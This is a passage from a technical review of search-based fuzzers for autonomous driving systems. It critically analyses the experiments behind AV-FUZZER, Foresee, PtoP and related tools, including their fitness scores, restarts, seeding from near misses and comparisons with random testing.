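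After the first few generations, a scenario with a low δ can become a seed. The main search pauses, and the local search fills a new population with copies of the seed. It doubles the mutation rate to 0.6, keeps the same fitness function and runs for five generations. If the best scenario it finds scores better than the seed, it replaces the seed in the main population. The main search then resumes. The fuzzer also reports any violations that occurred during the local search.

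The variants differ from the seed in only a few manoeuvres, but each difference can be large. For example, a mutation could replace a target speed of 20 m/s with one of 3 m/s. Small changes in timing may be harder to make. With only five slices per run, the fuzzer may be unable to shift the lead car's braking in the motorway scene by half a second, and would then have to get the same effect by changing the cars' speeds.

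The restart rule compares the current fitness with the average over the last five generations. Suppose δ is 12, 10, 9, 9 and 9 m in five successive generations. The average is 9.8 m, so a sixth value of 9 m still counts as an improvement. If δ stays at 9 m, the average also falls to 9 m two generations later, and the search restarts.

To restart the search, AV-FUZZER draws 1,000 random scenarios and keeps those whose trajectories differ most from those of earlier scenarios. It works out each car's path from the planned manoeuvres, takes its position once per second, and calculates the Euclidean distance to the earlier paths. This step does not need the simulator, which would take 60 hours to run all 1,000 scenarios.

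The paper does not give the population size, but it must have been small. In one of the two tests, AV-FUZZER created eight seeds in 10 hours and ran five generations of local search on each, or 40 generations in total. Ten hours allow about 167 simulations. Even if the main search had used none of them, local search could have run only about four per generation, or some 20 variants per seed. Suppose a seed turns into a crash only if one particular pair out of the ten changes, and a fifth of the possible replacements for that pair cause the crash. Each variant then has a 1 in 50 chance of crashing, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about one in three. Local search on this scale can therefore easily miss a failure that few small changes would produce, though it works well when many would.

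### The tests on Apollo 3.5

Li and colleagues tested version 3.5 of Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu. They simulated a freeway and an urban road in the LGSVL simulator. All the vehicles started from a standstill, and the ego vehicle had to drive to the far end of the road. For comparison, they also ran a random fuzzer and adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to steer the other vehicles towards a failure. Each method had 10 hours on each road.

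| | AV-FUZZER | Adaptive stress testing | Random fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations on the freeway | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Violations on the urban road | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Total in 20 hours | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Time to the first violation, freeway | 177 min | 296 min | none found |
| Time to the first violation, urban road | 162 min | 224 min | not reported |
| Types of violation found in 200 hours | 5 | 2 | 1 |

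The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance could account for some of these differences. If violations occurred independently and AV-FUZZER were only as good as the method it was compared with, it would find at least 13 of the 18 violations in the comparison with adaptive stress testing about 5 per cent of the time, and at least 13 of the 14 in the comparison with random testing less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Its lead over random testing is therefore fairly convincing, and its lead over adaptive stress testing less so. The violations are not independent, because local search produces variants of the same near miss, so both percentages are probably too low. Li and colleagues also tuned AV-FUZZER's mutation and crossover rates but mention no similar tuning of adaptive stress testing.

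The researchers reviewed the violations by hand and grouped them into five types, based on the vehicles' trajectories and the likely fault in Apollo. The paper describes one example of each type.

| Example | What happens | Other vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A car overtakes, cuts in closely and slows down. Apollo does not anticipate the cut-in and hits it from behind. | 1 |
| 2 | Apollo plans a long curve around two slow cars. The first accelerates, but Apollo keeps to its old path between two lanes and hits the second. | 2 |
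| 3 | A slow car drifts into Apollo's lane while Apollo is travelling fast. | 1 |
| 4 | The car that Apollo is following runs into a stationary car. | 2 |
| 5 | Apollo mistakes two cars side by side for one car in the next lane. | 2 |

At least the first of these has also happened on a real road. In Fremont, California, a Tesla overtook a Pony.ai test vehicle and merged into its lane, and the test vehicle rear-ended the Tesla.

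Over the full 200 hours, adaptive stress testing found only types 1 and 3, and the random fuzzer found only type 1. The numbering of the types appears to match that of the paper's examples, though the paper doesn't state this. If so, the other two methods found only failures that involve one other vehicle, and only AV-FUZZER found the three types that need two. One would expect this pattern if failures that depend on combinations are harder to reach.

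The random results also give a rough estimate of how rare the other types are. In 200 hours, the random fuzzer could run about 3,333 scenarios. By the rule of three, each type it never found makes up at most 0.09 per cent of the scenarios it draws, or about 1 in 1,100. AV-FUZZER found all four of those types in its first 20 hours. Even if each type were as common as 1 in 1,100, random testing would find all four in that time, about 333 runs, less than 1 per cent of the time. This comparison is better evidence for guided search than the violation count of 13 to 1, which repeated variants of one crash can inflate.

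### The chain collision

In example 4, Apollo is following a car that accelerates into a stationary one and stops almost at once. Apollo begins to brake when it is 7.3 m behind the car it is following and travelling at 41 km/h (11.4 m/s), but it needs at least 8.75 m to stop. With constant braking, it would hit the car at about 17 km/h.

Li and colleagues count the crash as Apollo's fault and suggest that it could have steered into the next lane if that was free. The verdict is debatable, because Apollo seems to have left enough room for the car ahead to make an emergency stop, though not for it to stop instantly. If Apollo started to brake half a second after the first impact, and the car ahead had been travelling at the same speed as Apollo, the gap at the first impact was 13 m. If the car ahead had instead braked as hard as Apollo can, Apollo would have stopped 7.3 m behind it.

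On the same assumptions, and taking d_safe as the current gap, δ was 13 − 8.75 = 4.25 m at the first impact, as it had been for as long as Apollo had followed at that speed and distance. It reached zero about 0.4 seconds after the impact and was −1.45 m when Apollo began to brake.

Now suppose the stationary car pulls away just in time, and the car behind it misses it by 10 cm. Apollo drives on at the same distance, and the lowest δ is 4.25 m, as it would be with nothing else on the road ahead. A run that came within 10 cm of a chain collision therefore scores the same as ordinary car following, so the fuzzer does not favour it as a seed. Adding the stopping distance of the car ahead does not help, because δ then stays at 13 m until the first impact and drops at once to 4.25 m.

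The result also depends on the comfortable deceleration, which the paper doesn't specify. A stopping distance of 8.75 m implies 7.4 m/s², which is closer to emergency braking. At 3 m/s², Apollo would need 21.6 m to stop, and δ would be about −9 m the whole time it followed the other car, so normal driving would score as unsafe.

The score provides some guidance because it favours scenarios in which Apollo drives fast and close behind another car, which the crash requires. The crash also requires the first impact, but that affects the score only once it has happened. A crash caused by a simple cut-in is easier to find. In an example that Li and colleagues use to explain their method, a car overtakes and leaves little space in front of the ego vehicle. The slower that car then drives, the lower δ becomes, so each step towards the crash improves the score.

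The starting positions and speeds probably made the chain collision easier to find. All vehicles start from a standstill, so the fuzzer does not have to stop a car in the right place. One car only has to stay where it is while the other drives into it.

The fitness function could reflect the danger earlier if it included the safety potential, δ, of the car ahead. At 41 km/h and with the same brakes, that car's δ would fall below zero when it was still 8.75 m, or about three-quarters of a second, from the first impact. Runs in which the car ahead narrowly missed the stationary car would then score well. Li and colleagues write that they monitor δ for every vehicle, but they describe the aim of the search as minimising the ego vehicle's δ. However, including the other vehicles would also make the search favour many scenarios in which they crash into each other without involving the ego vehicle.

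Jha and colleagues discuss a fatal accident with a similar structure. A Tesla on Autopilot was following a car that had another vehicle in front of it. After the car changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated and recognised the second vehicle too late. If d_safe is the distance to the closest object, the second vehicle does not affect δ until the car has moved out of the way.

### Why no new types appeared

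After the first 20 hours, Li and colleagues ran AV-FUZZER for another 90 hours on each road. It found 46 more violations, bringing the total to 59, but all of them were variants of the same five types. Li and colleagues interpret this as saturation. Apollo may still have had other types of violation that the encoding could not express, the score did not lead the search to, or the grouping was too coarse to distinguish.

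Violations also became less frequent, from one every 92 minutes in the first 20 hours to one every 235 minutes afterwards. The paper does not explain why. One possible cause is the restart rule, which keeps moving the search away from everything it has already tried, including the areas where it found crashes.

If the 46 later violations were independent draws, all unseen types together would make up at most 6.5 per cent of violations by the rule of three. But they are not independent, because of the adaptive bias that *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* describes in ordinary fuzzers. Even if they were, the limit would apply only to violations that this search tends to reach. The species estimate in *STADS* can't be used either, because Li and colleagues do not say how many violations belonged to each type.

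The grouping puts some separate faults under one type. In the third type, where a slow car drifts into Apollo's lane, Li and colleagues identify two. In one case, Apollo's prediction software put the car's speed at 0 m/s when it was 4.56 m/s, and failed to predict its path. In another, the prediction was correct, but the planner still had Apollo overtake across the car's path. Fixing either fault would leave the other in place.

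AV-FUZZER's encoding and oracle excluded some failures. Kim and colleagues concluded from the code that it could not have found 26 of the 34 bugs that their own fuzzer found. AV-FUZZER varies neither the weather nor the route, includes no pedestrians, and checks only for collisions between vehicles. In one of the bugs it would miss, a vehicle slips in a puddle, keeps increasing its torque, and loses control when it gets out, with no other road user involved. The figure of 26 illustrates how narrow the encoding is, but it doesn't measure how many failures AV-FUZZER missed in Apollo, because the 34 bugs come from two other driving systems and a simulator.

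The best evidence about the score comes from a later experiment in *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), where Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran AV-FUZZER on Apollo 7.0, on a straight road with two other cars. In three runs of 1,600 simulations each, it found five types of collision on average and never more than six. They compared it with a search that first looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. Starting from the same kind of random scenarios, that search found between 9 and 12 types.

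The encoding could therefore express at least 12 types, and AV-FUZZER levelled off at about half of them. Both methods caused about 300 collisions per run, so a shortage of crashes does not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the distance-based score, which keeps selecting similar scenarios as parents. In a stretch of 100 consecutive simulations, most of AV-FUZZER's collisions belonged to a single type. Late in its run, the conflict search found a type that depends on the timing of two cars. One car starts to merge into Apollo's lane, then turns back when the other begins to move, and Apollo does not slow down in time.

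This experiment has its own limits. Chen and colleagues developed the rival method, sorted the collisions into types by eye, and tested a different version of Apollo. In their set-up, AV-FUZZER caused a collision in about one simulation in five, compared with one in 56 in the original tests. Still, *MOSAT* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It presents another fuzzer for Apollo, which varies whole sequences of manoeuvres as well as single ones. This fuzzer found 11 types of violation, six more than earlier techniques found on the same road.

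It is still unknown whether Apollo 3.5 had more than five types of failure within AV-FUZZER's encoding. The later results make it likely that it did, and that the score kept the search from finding the others. Li and colleagues could have checked by fixing the five types and running the fuzzer again, since the score would then no longer steer the search towards known crashes.

### What local search and restarts contributed

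Li and colleagues removed the local search to see how much it had helped. They wrote that the mean time to a violation "is reduced by about 1.8x" without it, which would mean that local search made the fuzzer slower. But they were explaining why AV-FUZZER did better than the other methods, so they almost certainly meant that the mean time increases.

On that reading, the mean times would rise from 120 to 216 minutes on the freeway and from 75 to 135 minutes on the urban road. That would mean about seven violations in 20 hours instead of 13, still slightly more than the five from adaptive stress testing. If local search made no difference, a result of 13 to 7 or better in its favour would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time, so a single run cannot establish whether local search helps.

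The comparison also counts violations rather than types of violation. Local search makes variants of one near miss, so it could raise the number of violations without adding a new type. One road had five seeds and five violations, and the other had eight of each. If each seed led to one violation, local search was very reliable, but the paper does not report which seeds led to which violations.

Li and colleagues report no separate test of restarts. The trajectories in their five examples are about 64 m apart on average, which fits the idea that restarts move the search to new areas, but five independent random searches might have produced a similar spread.

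The same measurements suggest a weakness in the restart rule. Examples 2 and 4, the overtaking curve and the chain collision, are only 25 m apart, although they involve quite different mistakes by Apollo. A restart that prefers distant trajectories would tend to avoid one once the search had found the other. Distance between paths is a poor guide to differences in how road users interact. The same cut-in 80 m further down the road counts as distant. In the motorway scene, braking half a second earlier moves the lead car's stopping point by only 10 m but turns the near miss into a crash.

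Hu and colleagues at Baidu suggest that AV-FUZZER can get stuck at a near collision and that its restarts then find new trajectories about as slowly as a random fuzzer does. They ran AV-FUZZER, a random fuzzer and their own fuzzer on Apollo 5.0 for 40 simulations each. AV-FUZZER came within 3.57 m of a collision, the random fuzzer came within 8.92 m, and their own fuzzer caused two collisions. They call their explanation speculative, and 40 simulations are too few to test it, because AV-FUZZER needed about 45 to 49 simulations to find its first violation on each road in the original experiments. Hu and colleagues also varied the other vehicles' starting positions, which the original AV-FUZZER keeps fixed.

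Their suggestion is still plausible, because a restart changes where the search begins but not the score that guides it. Restarting loses little where the score is flat, since the search had no guidance there anyway. But if the score is misleading, as with the van on the hard shoulder, a new start is likely to lead back to the same slow car. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they ran AV-FUZZER with its restarts enabled. The collisions it found fell into groups descended from the same parents, and each group contained only one type of collision.

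## Experiments on seeding from near misses and on restarts

The AV-FUZZER results do not show how much local search and restarts each contribute. Later experiments come closer to separating the two.

### How Foresee chooses and varies near misses

The most detailed of these experiments tests Foresee, a tool Naziri and Stocco built to find failures by starting from runs that had none. A fuzzer that scores whole runs can overlook one that was uneventful except for two dangerous seconds. Foresee picks out those seconds, recreates the traffic just before them and varies it.

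Foresee chooses the moments using the recorded positions, speeds and headings. It first selects every vehicle that came within 10 m of the ego vehicle and every pedestrian who came within 50 m, then checks whether each one's path crossed the ego vehicle's. If it did not, Foresee makes small changes to the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turn, and keeps the road user if any of the altered paths passes within 2 m. This step accounts for slight differences in how the ADS drives from run to run. Foresee then ranks the moments by estimated risk of collision and breaks ties by how close the road user came.

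The tool cuts out a 6- or 10-second clip centred on each chosen moment and runs four variants of it. Each variant changes only the road user closest to the ego vehicle, by swapping its model for another of the same type or giving it a random steering angle. A swap can change the outcome because models differ in speed. In one of the paper's examples, a car crosses too slowly to hit the ego vehicle, but a faster replacement collides with it.

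The recreated scene may not match the original exactly. The paper lists position, heading and vehicle model among the things Foresee restores, but not speed. It also gives no separate count of crashes in unmodified clips, so some crashes could come from how a clip starts rather than from the mutation.

Naziri and Stocco used the tool to test InterFuser and TransFuser, two neural networks that combine camera images with laser-scanner data. The tests ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on 120 routes through one town. The routes cover five kinds of traffic situation, such as road users crossing ahead or an unprotected left turn. InterFuser failed on 17 of the unmodified routes and TransFuser on 9. Naziri and Stocco dropped those routes, which left 103 for InterFuser and 111 for TransFuser, and averaged their main results over three repetitions.

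### Foresee against fuzzing every second

Foresee did best on InterFuser with 10-second clips and up to four moments per run, finding about 94 collisions from 274 moments. To estimate how many it had missed, Naziri and Stocco also fuzzed every second of every run, with the same mutations and number of variants per clip. This exhaustive search found about 233 collisions, so Foresee found 40 per cent as many. With 6-second clips, it found 27 per cent as many (73 compared with 271).

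The exhaustive search took 66.5 hours and found about 3.5 collisions per hour, while Foresee took 6.4 hours and found about 14.6 per hour. That fourfold difference is the more useful figure for a tester with a fixed budget. Foresee's advantage may be even larger, because the paper elsewhere gives a total of about 43 days for the exhaustive runs, more than twice what the hourly figures imply.

The 40 per cent figure, which reflects what the forecaster passed over, is harder to interpret. Foresee found only 40 per cent as many collisions as the exhaustive search, but it may have found more than 40 per cent of the dangerous moments. The exhaustive search uses ten-second clips that start one second apart, so consecutive clips share nine seconds of traffic. Each dangerous moment therefore has about ten chances to produce a crash, and the search can count nearly the same crash several times.

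The reference search is also exhaustive only in time. It tries every second but varies only what Foresee varies, so neither search can find a crash that requires a car to brake earlier or a pedestrian to set off sooner. Four variants per clip is a small sample. If 5 per cent of steering angles lead to a crash at some moment, four random angles will all miss the crash 81 per cent of the time. So the figure does not mean that Foresee covered 40 per cent of the failure region.

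Foresee changes only one road user at a time, which is its largest gap for finding failures that need rare combinations. In the motorway near miss, the merging car is closest to the ego vehicle, so Foresee would change that car's model or steering. This might produce a crash, but it would miss the one in which the lead car brakes half a second earlier. If a failure needs changes to two road users, and a tenth of the possible changes to each would work, varying both together would find it once in 100 variants on average, but varying only one would never find it, however many moments the tool tried.

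Some of the collisions may also reveal little about the ADS. Naziri and Stocco call their mutations conservative, but the random steering angle can be anywhere from full left to full right. About 70 of the 94 collisions on InterFuser were sideways collisions with other vehicles. A neighbouring car that suddenly swerves can cause a crash that no driver could avoid, and the paper describes no check on who was at fault.

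### Random moments, unfamiliar images and nearby road users

To test the forecaster, Naziri and Stocco replaced it with other ways of choosing moments and kept the clips and mutations the same. One chose moments at random. Another used SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. SelfOracle is trained on images from normal driving, so when it reconstructs a camera image badly, the scene is probably unfamiliar, which it treats as a sign of risk. A third kept only Foresee's initial distance check and took the nearby road users in order of appearance.

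| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser: collisions | Per 100 moments | TransFuser: collisions | Per 100 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 24 | 23 | 13 |
| Any road user nearby | 30 | 9 | 34 | 9 |
| Foresee's full forecast | 94 | 34 | 28 | 16 |

The paper gives one count of test cases for Foresee, random selection and SelfOracle, so the rates for the last two are based on the assumption that each tested as many moments as Foresee.

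Across both systems, Foresee found 129 per cent more collisions than random selection and 38 per cent more than SelfOracle. Naziri and Stocco also describe it as 2.49 and 1.42 times faster, respectively. These speed figures compare the areas under curves of collisions found over time, so they partly reflect the same higher totals.

Foresee's advantage was clear on InterFuser, where it was statistically significant against random selection in all six settings and against SelfOracle in the four where Foresee tested more than one moment per run. The advantage was weak on TransFuser. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, was 0.11 against random selection in the setting shown in the table. All of the gain came from routes where road users cross ahead of the ego vehicle, where Foresee found 17 collisions and random selection found about 6.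 Random selection did slightly better on the other four kinds of route combined, finding 15 collisions to Foresee's 11.

Naziri and Stocco suggest that forecasting works better on InterFuser because it drives more stably, while TransFuser is more prone to failure. Their own counts do not support this explanation, since TransFuser failed on fewer of the unmodified routes and crashed less often after mutation. A simpler possibility is that TransFuser's failures depend less on crossing paths, which the forecaster checks for.

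On both systems, choosing moments when a road user was within the distance limit produced no more collisions per moment than choosing at random. On TransFuser, this method found more collisions in total than the full forecast (34 to 28), but it tested 384 moments instead of 179. The useful information seems to be whether the paths cross or nearly cross. However, the comparison does not test a ranking by distance, because the distance-limit method ignored how close each road user came once inside the limit.

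### Failures added to DriveFuzz's

Foresee can also follow another fuzzer and work on the runs in which that fuzzer found no failures. Naziri and Stocco tried this with Kim and colleagues' DriveFuzz. They ran two rounds of DriveFuzz and, after each, applied Foresee to the routes that still had no failure. On InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 33 failures and Foresee added 31. On TransFuser, DriveFuzz found 37 and Foresee added 17.

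So a route on which a round of DriveFuzz finds no failure can still contain failures close to its near misses. But Foresee used extra simulation time, and the experiment does not show what DriveFuzz would have found in that time. DriveFuzz's second round still found 15 new failures on InterFuser and 16 on TransFuser. DriveFuzz also learns from feedback over many rounds, and two rounds give it little chance to do so.

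### Which near misses turn into failures

Naziri and Stocco used the data from the exhaustive search to study how near misses that become crashes differ from those that don't. For each run they took the most critical interactions and recorded the lowest TTC, the distance and the relative speed. They then trained a classifier for each kind of route to predict from these three numbers which interactions would lead to a failure under fuzzing.

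The classifier caught between 64 and 86 per cent of the interactions that led to failure on four of the five kinds of route, and 31 per cent on the fifth, right turns across traffic. Its precision was between 0.12 and 0.41, so most of the interactions it flagged were false alarms. How good that precision is depends on the share of interactions that led to failure, which the paper does not report. If the share were 5 per cent, a precision of 0.12 would be more than twice that of flagging interactions at random.

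Some failures followed interactions that no distance-based score would select. On the routes with crossing road users, the lowest TTC before these failures was more than 1,482 seconds, with the road users over 150 m away and the gap closing at less than 3.1 m/s. At that speed, 150 m takes more than 48 seconds to close, but a 10-second clip took about 30 seconds to run because of traffic lights and stuck vehicles. The ego vehicle therefore probably hit somebody or something else, unless the mutation changed the speeds a great deal. On the left-turn routes, failures followed distances of 3.3 m or less and low relative speeds.

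The forecaster seems better at picking out a set of risky moments than at ranking them. On InterFuser with 10-second clips, the top-ranked moment in each run led to a collision in 24 of 88 cases, or 27 per cent. The rate was 38 per cent for moments ranked second and 37 per cent for those ranked third and fourth. Busier runs contribute more of the lower-ranked moments, which may explain part of the difference.

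Foresee found 30 failures in 144 tests of Apollo 8, and in 21 of them Apollo hit a fixed object such as a wall, a pole or a bench. When a nearby vehicle encroached on its lane, Apollo planned a sharp swerve, its steering began to oscillate, and it drifted off the road. The other vehicle set off the failure, but its distance from Apollo was a misleading measure of how close Apollo was to hitting the fixed object.

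How a fuzzer defines a near miss matters as much as whether it searches around one. Chen and colleagues looked for conflicts in time instead of small distances, and found about twice as many types of collision in Apollo as AV-FUZZER did.

### Seeds that are far apart

A search can also use near misses to decide where road users should start. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents PtoP, a tool that chooses starting positions for 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Another method then steers them during the run. To choose the positions, PtoP first generates random candidates and picks the one that differs most from everything already tried, much as AV-FUZZER does when it restarts. It then moves some road users towards positions that a neural network rates as hazardous, while keeping them apart.

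The network learns from near misses, because crashes alone are too rare to train it. Its training score combines three cues for each road user (closeness, heading and closing speed), each between 0 and 1, over five frames around the closest approach:

$$y = 1 - \prod_{t}\left(1 - s_t^{\text{dist}}\right)\left(1 - s_t^{\text{head}}\right)\left(1 - s_t^{\text{close}}\right)$$

Liang and colleagues prefer this score to TTC, which they consider unreliable outside car following. But its heading cue looks doubtful. As printed, the cue is 0 for two vehicles facing the same way and 1 for two facing opposite ways. An oncoming car that passes safely in its own lane would therefore get the highest possible value for this cue, unless a normalisation step that the paper does not specify changes that value.

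Liang and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 on four CARLA maps, with 400 runs per map and four repetitions. They removed parts of the seeding in turn and also ran the steering method alone from random starting positions. The table averages their results over the maps. A violation is a collision, crossing a solid line, running a red light, or standing still for more than 15 seconds when the way is clear.

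| Starting positions | Runs with a violation | Distance between violating scenarios (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Far apart, then moved towards hazards | 22.8% | 0.32 |
| Random, then moved towards hazards | 19.7% | 0.30 |
| Chosen by a genetic algorithm | 20.2% | 0.29 |
| Random | 19.9% | 0.29 |

Moving random starting positions towards hazards did not change the violation rate, and neither did using a genetic algorithm. Only the full method, which also spaces the seeds apart, improved on random positions, by about 12 violations in 400 runs. The experiment did not test seeds that were spaced apart but not moved, so the spacing might account for all of the gain. The distances compare positions and orientations, and a larger distance does not necessarily mean more kinds of failure.

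The hazard network also rates each road user separately, from its position relative to the ego vehicle, so its ratings cannot account for dangerous combinations. In one crash that PtoP found, a car accelerated behind a cyclist, the cyclist gave way by moving into Apollo's lane, and Apollo hit the cyclist. The network's separate ratings cannot reflect that the car was behind the cyclist. PtoP found this crash because the road users could react to each other during the run.

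An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that good seeds also need suitable mutations. Their fuzzer uses two predictors to select promising scenarios, then mutates them to bring vehicles closer together. The full version found 24 distinct violations in three hours, while a version that selected and mutated scenarios at random found 14. A version that kept both predictors but mutated scenarios at random stopped finding new violations.

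Seeding does not always help. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) compares seeded, random and mixed starting populations on three simulated vessels. The choice made no significant difference on two vessels, but on the third, the fully seeded search did worse than both other versions and plain random search. Ships are very different from road vehicles, but the result illustrates a general risk that a seeded population can keep a search in the wrong area.

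Seeds can also come from real crashes. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses a large language model to turn reports filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA into simulated scenarios. Of 2,295 crashes, 1,911 had a readable description. From these, Parashar and Fan kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, because those movements are easy to simulate. They sorted these crashes into 20 groups and generated one scenario for each group.

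Real crashes make plausible seeds, but these crashes are a poor source of rare combinations. The reports usually describe the ego vehicle and one other vehicle, and 91 per cent of the 235 crashes happened at intersections. The permitted movements don't include a lane change, so the scenarios would omit the cut-in in the motorway scene. A fuzzer could still start from these scenarios and add more road users, and Parashar and Fan suggest extending them to cover the longer-term reactions of other traffic.

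### Restarting after each failure

The clearest experiment on restarts varies the shape of the road and has no other traffic. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa, 2021) used a genetic algorithm to find roads on which a simulated car leaves its lane. One version kept evolving the same population after it found a failure. Another discarded the population and restarted from random roads. Each of these two had four runs of 5,000 seconds. A third version also restarted but favoured valid roads in the new population, and it had two runs of 10,000 seconds.

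| After a failure | Tests in total | Failures per run | Average distance between failing roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the population | 1,408 | 13 to 47 | 2 to 8 |
| Start from random roads | 1,419 | 1 to 3 | 84 to 120 |
| Start from mostly valid roads | 434 | 4 to 6 | 59 to 74 |

The distance between two roads is the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between two points moving forward along the curves, one on each, when their speeds are chosen to keep that gap as small as possible. Without restarts, the search found 119 failures across four runs, but most of the failing roads within a run were nearly identical. Two of the runs each had at least one pair of failing roads that were far apart, so by this measure the 119 failures amount to at least six different ones. The version with random restarts found eight failures, and they were far apart in every run that had more than one.

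Restarting therefore reduced the raw failure count by more than 90 per cent, with almost no loss of variety. The difference between eight and six is too small to show that restarting found more kinds of failure, and Klück and colleagues call the improvement slight. They attribute much of the reduction in the raw count to evaluating a new population. With 25 roads in a population and about 355 tests per run, each restart used 7 per cent of the budget before the search could resume. Most of the remaining time was presumably spent searching for the next failure from scratch.

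The same researchers entered two versions of the tool in a 2021 competition for test generators. GABExploit kept its population, and GABExplore restarted after each failure. In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) use the published competition results to compare both versions with their own tool. In five-hour runs, GABExploit found over 100 failures in some runs and none in another, while GABExplore found at most one failure in two of its five runs. In two-hour runs with a speed limit, GABExplore found at most one failure about 70 per cent of the time, and GABExploit found more failures overall, a statistically significant difference.

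Moghadam and colleagues conclude that GABExplore can produce more varied failures given enough time. That fits the earlier experiment, but the competition provides little evidence for it. GABExplore often found fewer than two failures, the minimum for measuring variety, so they had to leave it out of the statistical comparison.

Restarts could be more or less useful for traffic scenarios than for roads. After a restart, a search over roads has to get only a few curves right, but a search over traffic scenarios may have to line up several road users again, so each restart could take longer to recover from. But traffic failures can differ in more ways than roads do, so moving away from a known crash may be more useful. AV-FUZZER also uses a different trigger, restarting when its scores stop improving rather than after each failure.

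The evidence for traffic is only indirect. *PAFOT* (2024) describes a fuzzer that, like AV-FUZZER, searches locally around near misses and restarts at random, but it positions the other vehicles on a grid around the ego vehicle. In ten runs against CARLA's built-in driver, 3,981 of PAFOT's 4,945 scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 2,438 of 4,327 for AV-FUZZER and 997 of 4,000 for random testing. PAFOT started local search 185 times and AV-FUZZER 80 times.

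These counts show that most of PAFOT's collisions came from its main search. The paper attributes the scenarios beyond 4,000 to local search, which makes 945 for PAFOT. Even if all 945 had ended in a collision, the main search would still have produced 3,036 collisions in 4,000 scenarios, three times as many as random testing. Local search may also have helped indirectly by returning better scenarios to the main population. Restarts were active in every PAFOT run, so the experiment cannot show what they added. Collisions were also common in this experiment, occurring in a quarter of random scenarios, and a search has little need of local search or restarts to find common failures.

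## Comparisons with random testing and with mapped failure regions

Random testing draws each scenario independently from the fuzzer's encoding, without using the results of earlier runs. If a guided fuzzer and a random one use the same encoding, simulator, oracle and time, any difference in their results comes from the fitness function and the way the search uses it. Comparing two guided fuzzers can't show whether the guidance helps, because both might do worse than random testing. Random testing is also easy to write, and it supports the bounds on failure rates, which a guided search does not. Researchers still use it as a baseline. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, compares a new fuzzer for Apollo with both random testing and AV-FUZZER.

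Which method performs better depends on what researchers measure. Most count failures, as Li and colleagues did when they reported 13 violations for AV-FUZZER and 1 for random testing. But a high count can consist of variants of one crash. Measuring coverage of the failure regions is harder, because researchers have to know where those regions are. Sorokin and colleagues located them for a parking system that was simple enough to map.

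### The argument against Pareto optimisation

Their target is Pareto optimisation, a way to search with several scores without merging them into one. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If lower scores are better, scenario x dominates scenario x′ when

$$f_i(x) \le f_i(x') \text{ for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad f_j(x) < f_j(x') \text{ for some } j$$

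The scenarios that no other scenario dominates are Pareto optimal, and their scores form the Pareto front. The search tries to reach this front.

Suppose a run fails if the ego vehicle passes within 1 m of a pedestrian at more than 1 m/s. Run A passes at 0.5 m and 1.2 m/s, run B at 0.8 m and 2 m/s, and run C at 0.9 m and 1.5 m/s, so all three fail. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is closer and B is faster. But B dominates C, because B is both closer and faster. A Pareto search therefore tends to drop C, even though C is a failure and may have a different cause.

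Sorokin and colleagues make this argument in terms of dimensions. On a chart of distance against speed, the failures fill an area, while the front is a line along its edge. With m scores, the failures fill an m-dimensional region, and the front has at most m − 1 dimensions. Likewise, if n variables describe a scenario, the failure region has n dimensions, and the set of Pareto-optimal scenarios has at most n − 1. A search that converges on the front therefore ends up on a thin slice of the failure region, however long it runs.

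The argument assumes that the search optimises several numerical scores by dominance, that no score or variable is redundant, and that the oracle defines failure by ranges of those scores, so that failures fill a region of full dimension. It does not cover AV-FUZZER, which uses a single score, but the same concern is stronger there because the best value of one score usually belongs to one scenario or a few similar ones.

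The difference in dimension shows that the front is not the whole failure region, but it does not show how far the rest of the region lies from the front. For example, a line through the middle of a narrow region has no area but passes close to every point in the region. A tester can also keep the failures that the search finds on its way to the front. Sorokin and colleagues did this in their experiment, so their experiment is better evidence than the argument from dimension.

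The Pareto front is the right target for some tasks. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) look for corruptions of images, text and code that reduce a neural network's performance as much as possible while changing the input as little as possible. They tried all 1,296 combinations of four corruptions at six levels, so they knew the true front. NSGA-II, a widely used Pareto-based genetic algorithm, found it up to 2.15 times faster than the other search methods they tried. Finding the most ordinary traffic that still causes a serious crash is a similar task, but finding all the ways an ADS can crash is not.

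### Mapping the failures of a valet-parking system

Sorokin and colleagues tested an industrial product that parks a car without a driver. In the test, a pedestrian hidden behind an object walks out from the right and crosses the car's path. Three things vary: the car's speed (0.3 to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s) and the moment when the pedestrian sets off (0 to 5 seconds). Each run has two scores. The first is the distance between the car and the pedestrian, adjusted so that a pedestrian in front of the car counts as more dangerous. The second is the car's speed when they are closest.

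To map the failure region, Sorokin and colleagues took 25 values of each variable and simulated all 25³ = 15,625 combinations. The paper gives the time as 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another. They applied three oracles, each with a stricter definition of failure than the last, and 558, 90 and 62 combinations failed (3.6, 0.6 and 0.4 per cent). This map is a better reference than the exhaustive search that Naziri and Stocco used for Foresee, which tried every second of a run but only four variants of each clip.

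Sorokin and colleagues then measured how well each method's failures cover the map. Their measure, the Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), is the average distance from a failing grid point to the nearest failure that the method found:

$$CID(A, Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z} \min_{x \in A} \lVert z - x \rVert$$

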